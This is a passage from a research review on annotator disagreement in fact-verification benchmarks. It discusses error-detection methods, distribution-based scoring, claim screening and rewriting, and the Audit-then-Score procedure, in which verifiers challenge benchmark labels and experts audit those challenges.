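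Bowman and Dahl describe a simpler option, which is to discard such items from the test set along with the mislabelled ones. Researchers can still test some ambiguous language, for example with a multiple-choice question that has one debatable answer and several plainly wrong ones. Bowman and Dahl explain that keeping contested items with a majority label does harm because a model trained on the benchmark can learn which reading most annotators prefer. The model can then outscore any individual person, who reports only their own reading.

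Plank objects that discarding low-agreement items wastes data, and cites evidence that models trained only on high-agreement items can perform worse. That argument is mainly about training. If contested claims are removed from a test set, nobody finds out how a verifier handles them.

Keeping the variation takes a lot of annotation time because each item needs many labels. At the pace of Seo and colleagues' annotators, collecting ten labels for every item in their original pool would take nearly 1,170 hours, whereas their review of the screened items took about 46.

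Both policies also need a way to tell a contested item from a mislabelled one. Counting labels can't do that, because in a four-to-one split the lone vote may come from a careless annotator or from one who noticed something the others missed.

### Labels, explanations and second thoughts

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest procedure for separating the two. Four annotators (three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) worked through 500 NLI items in two rounds.

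In the first round, each annotator gave an item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. They could also answer "I don't know". This produced 1,933 explained labels. Counting each distinct label once per item gives 878 labels, an average of 1.76 per item.

The second round began at least a month later. The same annotators saw all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Unlike in ordinary adjudication, they did not have to settle on one answer. A label counts as an error only if none of the annotators who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it.

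In one item, the premise states that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, because marginal costs are very low. The hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators gave all three labels:

| Label | Explanation, in brief | Its author in round two | Other annotators who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Five dollars for a newspaper | Rejected it | 0 of 3 |
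| Neutral | The premise covers only how low the price may be | Accepted it | 3 of 3 |
| Neutral | The premise gives no maximum | Accepted it | 3 of 3 |
| Contradiction | The premise has 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected it | 2 of 3 |

Only "neutral" survives the second round, although the item looked badly contested after the first. The annotator who chose "contradiction" had apparently mistaken the lowest price for the only price, and noticed the error on rereading. Two other annotators still accepted the explanation for "contradiction", so it would have stayed in the dataset as a legitimate minority label if the majority of the other annotators had decided.

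Across the dataset, 749 of the 878 labels survived, and the other 129 (14.7%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 37.6% of the items were "self-identified as errors". That is 188 items, more than the number of wrong labels, so this figure must use a looser definition of error, perhaps counting any item on which an annotator withdrew an explanation. The error rate also depends heavily on who judges the labels, since a majority of the other annotators would have rejected 236 of them, or 27%.

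Much of the variation was genuine by the annotators' own standard. Each item could have at most three labels, and 749 labels survived, so at least a quarter of the items kept two or more. Neither this share nor the error rate applies to benchmarks in general, because the researchers drew their items from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The procedure is also slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on it, for a combined total of about 20 minutes per item.

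Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether less laborious methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures how close to the top the real errors rank, and a random order scores 14.7%.

| Method | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7% | 18 |
| Datamaps | 22.8% | 24 |
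| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 46 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other annotators in round two | 46.5% | 47 |

Datamaps and Metadata Archaeology, which belong to the same family as confident learning, did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4 had an advantage because it read the annotators' explanations and rated each one. It found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the human judges did.

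Of the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked as most suspect, 54 were correct, and at least 43 of those came from items with several valid labels. GPT-4 often flagged a legitimate minority reading as an error but seldom flagged a label that was the only valid answer. An audit that relies on a model's disagreements to find wrong labels could make the same mistake.

The annotators' votes score highly partly because of how an error is defined. A label is dropped only when everyone who gave it changes their mind, so a label that one annotator gave is more likely to count as an error than a label that all four gave, regardless of its merits.

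### Explanations from models

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators in both rounds with language models. Four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, wrote explanations for the same 500 items. They could decline to explain a label they could not reasonably justify, but they hardly ever did. On average, three of the models explained all three labels, and the fourth explained 2.87 of them. So a plausible argument for a verdict is very weak evidence that a careful person would reach it.

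In the second round, the models scored each explanation between 0 and 1, and a label counted as an error if all its explanations fell below a threshold. The scores depended heavily on what else the model was shown. The larger Llama model gave its own explanations an average of 0.85 when it scored them one at a time, but 0.64 when it was also shown the other models' explanations. Even then it kept 2.33 labels per item, compared with 1.50 for the human annotators. Its average precision of 26.8% was the best of any configuration, and the two small models ranked errors little better than chance. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

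Zuo and colleagues make a stronger case for their method with a different test. They trained small models on the labels and measured how well these models predicted the choices of 100 crowd workers on other items. The predictions got worse when they removed the errors found by human annotators. Removing the errors found by language models improved the F1 scores, but brought the predicted label shares closer to the crowd's in only one case. This is an odd test of error detection, because the crowd's choices include its own mistakes. Some of the 100 workers may have chosen a label that its author withdrew, and deleting that label would then move the training data away from the crowd's choices without making the data less accurate.

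*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found the opposite failing in models used to check grammar benchmarks, which pair an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one. When the models had to choose between the two sentences, they nearly always chose the one labeled acceptable. On the English benchmark BLiMP, a panel of three models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, while human judgments failed to support the label on 5.5%. No model's judgments were worth more than those of one human judge. Models that accept almost every recorded label can't show which items are contested, and neither can models that justify every possible label.

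### Scoring a verifier against several labels

If a benchmark keeps the range of human labels, its makers need another way to score a verifier. The usual approach compares the verifier's probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, did this for ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 labels per item. One measure they used is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

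KL = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i), summed over the labels i

Here p_i is the share of annotators who chose label i, and q_i is the verifier's probability for it. A perfect match gives 0.

On one ChaosNLI item, 72 annotators chose entailment, 25 neutral and 3 contradiction. Translated into fact verification, that is 72% for "supported", 25% for "not enough information" and 3% for "refuted". Four imaginary verifiers would score as follows:

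| Verifier | Supported | Not enough information | Refuted | Matches majority label | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.005 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.62 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | No | 0.21 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | No | 2.22 |

For B, the sum is 0.72 × ln(0.72/0.98) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.01) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) = −0.22 + 0.80 + 0.03, or about 0.62. Nearly all of the penalty comes from B giving a probability of only 0.01 to the label that a quarter of the annotators chose. Accuracy counts A and B as correct and C as wrong, but C has a lower KL divergence than B. Whether C should rank above B depends on the use. Someone who sees only the final verdict would prefer B, while someone deciding which claims to send to a human fact-checker would prefer C.

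Many verifiers return a verdict without probabilities, so researchers using this method have to run them repeatedly and count the answers. If a verifier never gives a label that some annotator chose, the KL divergence is infinite. Nie and colleagues also used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

Estimating a distribution also requires many annotators. If five people had labelled the item above, there would have been a 24% chance that none of them chose "not enough information". Most fact-verification benchmarks have fewer than five labels per claim.

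A model's probabilities also don't automatically reflect how people differ. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fine-tuned the language model BERT on each dataset and examined only the pairs where its top label matched the majority's. Its probabilities still fitted the human labels far worse than they would have if people had chosen labels at the rates BERT predicted. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about newer models that label emotions.

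Jiang and de Marneffe point out that even an exact distribution of labels can have two causes. A 72–25 split may come from people who share one uncertain judgment, or from two groups who read the text differently and are each sure of their answer. In the second case, rewording the claim might remove the split. For this reason, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue in *From Disagreement to Understanding* that systems should identify the source of an ambiguity as well as predict how annotators will divide.

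### Forcing a choice

A single annotator may also see more than one reasonable answer, and a form that accepts only one hides this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied this problem for automated judges, which are models that rate the output of other models, as many verifiers do. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating.

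They illustrate it with a yes-or-no item on which 20% of raters find only "yes" reasonable, 50% find only "no" reasonable, and 30% would accept either. If everyone must pick one answer and the last group splits evenly, 35% answer "yes" and 65% "no". If raters may instead tick every answer they find reasonable (a response set), 50% tick "yes" and 80% tick "no".

Nobody can work out the second pair of figures from the first, because the same 35–65 split would appear if no rater had any doubts and 35% thought the answer was "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that this is possible only if the instructions cover every such case, for example with a "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable. FEVER's "not enough information" label doesn't serve this purpose, since it means that evidence is missing, not that the evidence fits two verdicts.

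This can distort comparisons between judges. Suppose an automated judge has the same doubts as the human raters on this item, but always answers "yes" when in doubt. It will answer "yes" 50% of the time, compared with 35% for the humans, and will appear to disagree with them. A judge with very different doubts could match the 35% by chance.

The researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency and NLI. For each measure of agreement, they picked the top-scoring judge and checked how well it would do in practical uses such as filtering out toxic comments. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last when the researchers measured agreement with forced choices. When they used response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. In the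 published version, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual method can select a judge up to 31% worse than the one their method selects.

These reversals depend on an assumption about how often a rater who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. The researchers had no response sets from people, so they simulated them from real forced choices, varying this rate over a range taken from the models' own behaviour. When the rate was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure, a KL divergence, selected judges nearly as good as those chosen with response sets. The study therefore shows that forced choices can mislead, but not how often they do so with real annotators. Finding out would take fairly little annotation, since 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to correct most of the distortion in the simulations.

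### When variation becomes an excuse

Treating every split among annotators as legitimate variation would mean never counting an annotator as careless or a verifier as wrong. Another item in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' dataset shows why that is a problem. Its premise is that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and its hypothesis is that they helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "contradiction", but one also entered "entailment", explaining that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand. That explanation has nothing to do with Jesuits and presumably belongs to another item. In the second round, all four annotators rejected it as a reason for "entailment". Counting the first-round labels alone would have given "entailment" one vote in five.

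The clustering test guards against slips of this kind, since random mistakes don't form a second cluster that predicts new ratings. It doesn't guard against many people misreading a text in the same way. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes such a case, using sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a missing activity such as reading. Crowd workers disagreed in ways that the researchers could not dismiss as noise, yet typically only one label was correct. A disagreement that persists with more annotators is therefore not random, but it may still be a mistake. Someone has to examine the annotators' reasons to tell a second reading from a shared misreading, which is the best argument for collecting explanations and not just more labels.

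Explanations don't fully solve the problem, because people defend their own misreadings. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators stood by 92 explanations for "neutral" that lacked majority support from the other annotators. Under the dataset's rule, each of those explanations makes "neutral" a valid label.

Likewise, not every verdict on a contested claim is acceptable. Verifier D in the example above assigns high confidence to a label that 3 people in 100 chose, and its KL score is by far the worst. A rule that accepts any label some annotator gave would mark it correct, even if those three people chose it by mistake. Bowman and Dahl would accept several answers only where trustworthy annotators support them, so the result would depend on how the benchmark's makers decide whom to trust.

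Measuring how much of the disagreement people share is a more exact approach. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates annotation errors caused by ambiguity in the task from those caused by the model, and uses a small test with human annotators to estimate the first kind. Suppose careful people disagree with the gold label on 10% of a benchmark's claims and a verifier disagrees with it on 25%. Ambiguity can hardly explain the whole 25%, and it may explain much less than 10 points if the verifier's disagreements fall on claims where the people all agreed.

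## The view that the claim itself is at fault

Some researchers blame the claim itself, which those who correct labels and those who preserve human variation both take as given. They argue that people and verifiers often disagree because the sentence has no factual content or lacks a detail the verdict depends on, and that arguing about the label can't fix either problem. They think benchmark makers should remove or reword such sentences before anyone labels them.

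In one example from ExpertQA, a language model replied to an expert, "Perhaps you could narrow down your question", and suggested specifying a time period or a location. The annotators labelled this sentence "definitely incorrect". Huang and colleagues' verifier classified it as "supported" because guides to research methods recommend narrow questions. Neither verdict makes sense, since the sentence is only a suggestion to the user.

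### Screening out sentences that nobody can check

Huang and colleagues use the label "none" in their own benchmark for sentences with no verifiable claim. They list six kinds: headings and signposts, plans for the future, research questions, opinions, citation lists, and speculation such as "This technique could revolutionize personalized medicine". When they reviewed their verifier's 90 disagreements with ExpertQA, they judged that 14 involved sentences that arguably should never have had a factual label. Screening out such sentences would have prevented about a sixth of the disagreements.

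Many sentences are harder to classify because they mix fact with judgment or advice. For example, Factcheck-Bench labels as "false" the claim that China's Olympic success has been remarkable. The verifier disagreed, citing the country's high medal counts since 1984, and Huang and colleagues relabelled the claim "unverifiable". Another ExpertQA sentence advises readers to verify that their website is safe and trustworthy, yet they accepted it as true because it reflects good practice. The verifier had given the same reason when it defended the sentence about narrowing down a question. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their verdict on the website sentence depends on whether ExpertQA treats recommendations as verifiable.

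Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, tried to define in advance which claims can be verified. VeriScore measures how factual a long text is by extracting claims from it, searching Google for each one and counting how many the results support. Earlier systems such as SAFE extracted every statement, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify it, such as its place and time. The extracting model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace a pronoun with a name. It found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in stories written by GPT-4 and 2.31 in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books, so the definition separates very different kinds of text.

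Annotators still disagreed about some of the claims that passed. Three of them judged the same 50 claims against the search results and split on nine. Song and colleagues traced these splits to four sources. Sometimes an annotator made a slip, such as misreading a name. Sometimes the annotators interpreted the claim or the evidence differently, for example over "can" and "could". Some claims were long and complicated. In other cases, the evidence supported the claim only indirectly, and one annotator missed the connection. Better wording might have prevented the splits over interpretation and long claims, but not the slips.

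A claim can also be verifiable in form and still never get a verdict. In the full study, annotators found the search results inconclusive for 135 of the 320 claims. Song and colleagues followed up 15 of these by reading the full web pages and searching further. Two were too vague to check, and a web page settled a third. For the remaining 12, more searching turned up only weak evidence against one of the claims. If a benchmark forces a true-or-false label onto claims like these, a verifier may disagree with the label simply because neither the labeler nor the verifier had enough evidence.

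### Screening without the document

Seo and colleagues screened statements more strictly before the audit that produced CLEARFACTS. Llama 3.1 405B classified each statement, without its document, as verifiable, ambiguous or unverifiable. The prompt told it to avoid "verifiable" when in doubt. They kept only the verifiable statements, which removed about 42% of the examples.

The share varied widely among the 14 source benchmarks. In a follow-up test on 100 statements from each, the model rejected 6 from Reveal and 85 from RAGTruth. It rejected 38 from Factcheck-Bench, whose makers had judged 661 of their 678 claims worth checking. A claim can be worth checking and still be badly worded, so the two standards differ, but the gap between the results is large for a single benchmark.

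Several of the rejected statements look easy to check against their documents, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept" and a sentence that reports a four-star rating from three reviews without naming the business. Nobody can check these in isolation, but the verifier had to decide whether a document supports the statement, and the document would normally make clear which employees or which business is meant. The screen also let through all the items that later went into GRAYFACTS, many of which, like the statement about Terry Richardson, become unclear only when read with their document.

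Seo and colleagues accepted part of this drawback deliberately because they wanted every remaining statement to be verifiable, even if the screen rejected many good ones. The 42% is therefore not an estimate of how many statements are defective. The resulting test is cleaner, but it is a poor test for sentences taken from the middle of a longer answer, which are common in practice.

A milder filter can also discard good claims. SAFE has a step that removes claims irrelevant to the user's question. When Song and colleagues ran this step on 211 claims from five texts, it removed 11% of them, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles. The other 42% were tautologies or not claims, so the filter was right to remove them.

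### Claims that become unclear beside the evidence

In *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) studied ambiguity between claims and evidence on a large scale. They had crowd workers rewrite search engine users' yes-or-no questions as statements, keeping as many of the original words as possible. FEVER's claims are altered Wikipedia sentences, so their wording tends to fit the evidence. Search engine users haven't seen the evidence when they write their questions, and they often leave out a distinction that the answer depends on.

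One claim in the dataset is that it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation. Its ambiguity becomes apparent only when it is read with the Wikipedia passage, which is about recording people secretly. Some annotators judged the claim refuted because recording someone openly is legal. Others chose "neutral" because the claim does not specify whether the recording is secret.

The dataset, AmbiFC, has 10,722 claims and 51,369 claim-passage pairs. Two annotators marked each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral, and three more annotated it if either of the first two chose supporting or refuting. Annotators could flag a supporting or refuting verdict as uncertain, or a neutral passage as relevant. Pairs with at least one such flag form the "uncertain" subset, which holds 52% of all pairs.

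Glockner and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows the number of annotators to vary. Among pairs with at least five annotations, alpha was 0.55 in the certain subset and 0.21 in the uncertain one, so the annotators' own doubts were a good predictor of disagreement. The researchers also labelled linguistic features of the items and found that disagreement correlated strongly with underspecification, as in the Illinois claim, and with inferences about what is probable but not certain.

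Carelessness also explains some of the disagreement. The researchers reviewed about 12,500 annotation tasks and found that annotators had not followed the guidelines in 3.2% of them. If such mistakes were independent, about 15% of the passages with five annotations would contain at least one. Glockner and colleagues nevertheless treat every annotation as a valid perspective, so some of the ambiguity in the dataset is probably annotator error.

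These results only partly support blaming the claim. About two thirds of the claims appear in both subsets, because no annotator had doubts when the claim was paired with one passage, but at least one did when it was paired with another. A screen based only on the claim can't separate these cases. Defenders of this view could answer that a more precise claim, such as "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation secretly", would have been clear with every passage.

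Glockner and colleagues kept the ambiguous claims and trained models to predict a soft label, meaning the share of annotators who chose each verdict. The best system learned from these shares both to select relevant sentences and to reach a verdict. Models trained on ambiguous pairs handled underspecification and the other linguistic features better, which is a reason to keep these claims at least in training data.

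### Rewriting the claim

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, object that readers find soft labels hard to interpret. They propose rewriting the claim to spell out a reading that the evidence plainly supports, a task they call claim disambiguation.

Most of the claims came from the AmbiFC items on which annotators had disagreed most. An annotator read a claim with its evidence, labelled it "supported", "refuted", "ambiguous" or "unsubstantiated", and rewrote it so that the evidence would support it. The next annotator received the rewritten claim as if it were an original and did the same, until someone labelled the claim "supported". If three rewrites weren't enough, the final version stated that the evidence leaves the matter unclear. This produced 1,501 pairs of original and revised claims, and about half of the claims needed only one rewrite.

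| Original claim | Evidence, in brief | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| You can get held back in 7th grade | Some countries make pupils repeat a year, and others forbid it | You can get held back in 7th grade in certain countries |
| Eric Clapton did sing Knocking on Heaven's Door | Bob Dylan wrote the song, and Clapton covered it | Eric Clapton did sing a cover of Knocking on Heaven's Door |
| The king of Cambodia does have power | The king has no political power, but one king had much influence | The king of Cambodia has no political power, but has had influence |

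The first rewrite works as its supporters hope, because it adds the missing detail and leaves little to argue about. The Clapton claim hardly needed rewriting, because someone who sings a cover of a song still sings the song. An annotator who rejected the original claim was probably wrong, and rewriting the claim makes that mistake look like an ambiguity.

The Cambodian example raises a more serious problem, because the rewritten claim is true even though anyone who meant that the king has political power was wrong. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos state that a rewrite isn't meant to represent what the speaker intended. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why people disagree, but a fact-checker has to judge the claim that someone made. The rewritten claims also couldn't serve as a benchmark without the refuted readings, since a verifier that always answered "supported" would get every rewritten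 claim right.

A rewrite can also change the subject of the claim. One claim said that no one died in the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and the evidence mentioned 145 deaths in a blizzard that the same storm caused. A rewrite about the blizzard deaths would be true but no longer about the bridge. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos told their evaluators to mark down such rewrites.

People also make new mistakes when they rewrite claims. The annotators' entry test was to correct the claim that gold is the highest award an album can get. The evidence lists several higher awards, ending with diamond, but about 21% of the rewrites put platinum or multi-platinum at the top. These annotators had apparently stopped reading once they had enough evidence to reject the original claim. Later, crowd workers judged 82% of the human rewrites in a sample of 50 test items to be good disambiguations, compared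 with 72% for the best model. Common faults in the models' rewrites included leaving an unclear claim unchanged and inventing details that weren't in the evidence.

### Models disagree about what is checkable

Anyone working with claims at scale will want a model to decide which ones need screening or rewriting. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can make a similar decision about rules for AI agents. A simple program can check some of the conditions in these rules, such as keeping logs for 24 months, but others, such as giving an adequate disclosure, require judgment. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) sorted 832 separate conditions into these two groups, producing about 22,000 labels across variations in the instructions and the wording.

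The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with pairwise kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. Kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance. GPT-4o called only 41 of these conditions checkable by program, while Llama chose 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. The order reversed on 73 rules for an agent that handles credit, where GPT-4o chose 62 and Llama 48. A benchmark maker therefore can't simply pick the strictest model, because the strictest model varies with the material.

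Some models also gave inconsistent labels. Rhodes put conditions into template phrases that did not change their meaning. Opus reversed at least one of its labels on 33% of the contested conditions and 5% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o did so on 44% and 7%. Sonnet's labels were stable in this test but not when another model paraphrased the conditions. Rhodes concludes that every model becomes unstable under some rewording, but Llama's figures don't support that, because it reversed labels about as often on clear conditions as on contested ones.

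More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but the answers they agreed on were often wrong. Rhodes added a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. On the AI Act, the share of conditions on which the four models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. But on the 71 legal and financial conditions where the new instructions made the models unanimous, their shared answer was right only 58% of the time, while always answering "checkable" would have been right 75% of the time. With eight different but equally correct examples, the models became unanimous on a partly different set of conditions and were right on 76% of those.

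These accuracy figures are less reliable than the disagreement figures because a language model assigned the reference labels for the legal and financial texts. Rhodes also had one person sort 53 financial rules, and the models again agreed little with each other on those, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.48. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so newer models may be more consistent. The task is also stricter than screening factual claims, since evidence can settle many claims that a simple program can't check. The percentages therefore don't apply to fact verification, but a similar pattern seems likely. Most models would presumably accept a sentence about the height of the Eiffel Tower and reject one about the best flavour of ice cream, but differ over China's Olympic record or advice on website security.

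Seo and colleagues screened statements with one model and one prompt, so another model might have kept a noticeably different set. Requiring several models to agree would be safer, but the benchmark would lose most of its valid claims. In Rhodes's test on legal and financial conditions, 97% of the conditions that all four models called checkable were checkable according to the reference labels, but this rule found only 21% of the checkable conditions. The claims left in such a benchmark would probably be the easiest.

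## The view that labels should stay open to challenge

Some labels are disputed even though the claim is clear and the annotators made no mistake. For example, the label on the SciFact claim about ADHD medications matches the abstract, but newer studies may support the opposite conclusion. Correcting such a label once is not enough, because the next study could overturn the correction. Some researchers therefore want benchmarks to treat every label as provisional and accept challenges backed by better evidence, including those from the verifier under test.

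Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called Audit-then-Score. They wanted to test verifiers on deep research reports, the long literature surveys that AI agents write after searching the web. A sentence in such a report can draw on several papers, and in a pilot study a single difficult claim could take hours to check. Audit-then-Score keeps the same questions and revises the answers, while other benchmarks stay current by adding new questions.

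### How a challenge changes a label

Version t of the benchmark is a list of N records. Each record holds a claim c, the report d that contains it, the current label y and the rationale ρ for that label:

B_t = {(c_i, d_i, y_i, ρ_i)}

The label is "supported", "contradictory" or "inconclusive". The verifier under test, called the challenger, returns its own verdict ŷ_i and rationale ρ̂_i for every claim. Where its verdict differs from the label, it submits both as a proposal. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another agent, compares the two rationales and accepts the proposal if the new one has better evidence or reasoning. The accepted proposals form the set ΔB_t:

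ΔB_t = {(c_i, d_i, ŷ_i, ρ̂_i) : ŷ_i ≠ y_i and the auditor prefers ρ̂_i to ρ_i}

B_{t+1} = B_t ⊕ ΔB_t

The symbol ⊕ means that accepted proposals overwrite the old labels and rationales, while all other records stay unchanged. The challenger's score, calculated only after this update, is the share of its verdicts that match the labels in B_{t+1}.

Huang and colleagues deliberately put an error in one of the claims they wrote for their study. According to the claim, grit, or perseverance, was the primary factor in the listening scores of 245 people learning a language with Duolingo, and motivation and age had little influence. In the original sentence, grit was one of several factors, including motivation and age.

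Suppose an expert labels a claim "supported", with the rationale that the study links grit to listening. A challenger finds the study, returns "contradictory" and cites the results for motivation and age. The auditor sees that the expert's rationale covers only half of the claim and accepts the challenger's proposal. The next version of the benchmark labels the claim "contradictory" and gives the challenger's rationale, and the challenger gains a point that it would have lost under the old label. If the auditor had found that the study did not contain those results, the label would have stayed "supported" and the challenger would have lost the point. A later challenger can reopen the case in either event, but it needs a stronger rationale than the one on record.

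### Experts alone and experts as auditors

To test the procedure, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, and three research agents each wrote two reports in reply. The student then chose three reports to check, one from each agent. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies that only five students took part.

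The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those that mattered most to its conclusions and those that an automatic verifier had doubted. They hid 143 claims with known answers, called micro-golds, among the 621 claims in the test set. They made 120 of these by introducing an error into a real sentence, following a list of mistakes that research agents had made in the pilot study. One altered sentence swaps the papers behind two findings, and another changes one resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. The other 23 micro-golds are true claims with a narrow scope and an explicit citation, which a language model and then a person checked against the source. Planting errors takes little work, because the researchers only have to confirm that their change made the sentence wrong.

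The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Working alone, they got 87 of the 143 micro-golds right, or 60.8%. They then audited three agents in turn, without being told how good each one was. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4.1. The second was the researchers' own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, also on GPT-4.1, and the third was DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. The experts' accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The last gain, of 4.9 points, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9.

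*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, the researchers' account for a general audience on Amazon Science, explains that an expert who starts from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases.

Huang and colleagues also recorded how the experts responded to the agent. The counts are calculated from the percentages they reported. The totals match the first audit, in which accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%.

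| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Share | Micro-golds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The experts did more than copy the agent. They accepted 32 of its 40 correct challenges and rejected 19 of its 23 wrong ones. The agent was right on 104 of the micro-golds, so copying it would have given them an accuracy of 72.7%. Judging every challenge correctly would have given them 88.8%. On the remaining 16 claims, the expert and the agent made the same mistake, so there was no challenge to review.

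### Practice or help

The experts worked on the same reports in every round and saw many of the claims again. Each agent was also stronger than the one before, so the experts gained practice and received better help at the same time. Huang and colleagues had no group that relabelled the claims without an agent, so their results don't show how much of the improvement would have come from a second look alone.

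The 16 claims that both sides got wrong are a weak control for the effect of the agent's rationale. The experts corrected none of them, but the procedure sends only disagreements to the auditor, so the experts had little reason to look at those claims again. Their good record of rejecting wrong challenges doesn't show that the rationale helped either, because a careful second look without it would also lead an expert to keep correct labels and change wrong ones.

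Huang and colleagues explain that later rounds took less time partly because the experts had become familiar with the reports, claims and evidence. This familiarity probably made them more accurate too.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a design that could separate the two effects. The design randomly assigns people to different kinds of practice, including a group that spends the same amount of time on an unrelated activity. Perhaps one or two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI. This measures lasting skill, but Audit-then-Score would need only a simpler version, in which half of the experts review their disputed labels with the agent's rationale and the other half review theirs for equally long without it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) made a similar comparison, measuring how accurately people verified facts with and without an AI assistant.

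### What the planted errors measure

Of the 143 micro-golds, 120 contain errors, whereas only 27% of the other test claims are unsupported. An expert who marked every micro-gold as unsupported would therefore score 83.9%, far more than the experts achieved alone.

This makes 60.8% a poor estimate of how accurate the experts' ordinary labels were. If their 87 correct answers came from confirming 19 of the 23 true claims and catching 68 of the 120 errors, the same rates would give them about 76% accuracy on the ordinary claims. The improvement could also partly reflect growing suspicion, because an expert who becomes quicker to reject claims will score higher on the micro-golds but may label the other claims less accurately.

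Suspicion can't explain the whole improvement. To reach 130 correct answers, the experts must have caught at least 107 of the planted errors and confirmed at least 10 of the true claims. Separate accuracy figures for the two kinds of micro-gold would show how much of the gain came from better judgment, but Huang and colleagues report only the combined accuracy.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones research agents make on their own. A swapped citation, for example, is a simpler mistake than an overstated claim. One report claimed that reinforcement learning is the most promising approach to scheduling in changing environments. The expert labelled this "inconclusive" after finding that recent surveys did not establish it. No single source refutes the claim, and it takes a good knowledge of the field to see that it goes too far.

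Convincing examples of errors can still leave out much of the natural range. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 84% of the model-made submissions for students' work, but the errors were cleaner and less varied than real ones. Two types made up about two thirds of the model's errors. Huang and colleagues based their errors on real failures, which should help but may not solve the problem.

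About a month after the last audit, the experts confirmed 99.3% of the micro-gold answers. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the researchers had shown the experts the answers and explained their method for making the claims.

### Agents as auditors

Huang and colleagues plan to use agents for most future audits, so they repeated the experiment without people. Each of the three agents gave its own verdicts, then audited each of the others by choosing between that agent's verdicts and its own. In every pairing, the verdicts after the audit were more accurate on the micro-golds than the audited agent's original verdicts. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing. They infer that the evidence available to the auditor mattered more than its skill at weighing it, and that only better verifiers can bring in new evidence.

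These agents worked from saved verdicts and had no earlier rounds to learn from, so practice can't explain their gains. This supports the idea that comparing two rationales is useful in itself, though an agent might also have improved by just trying the same claim twice.

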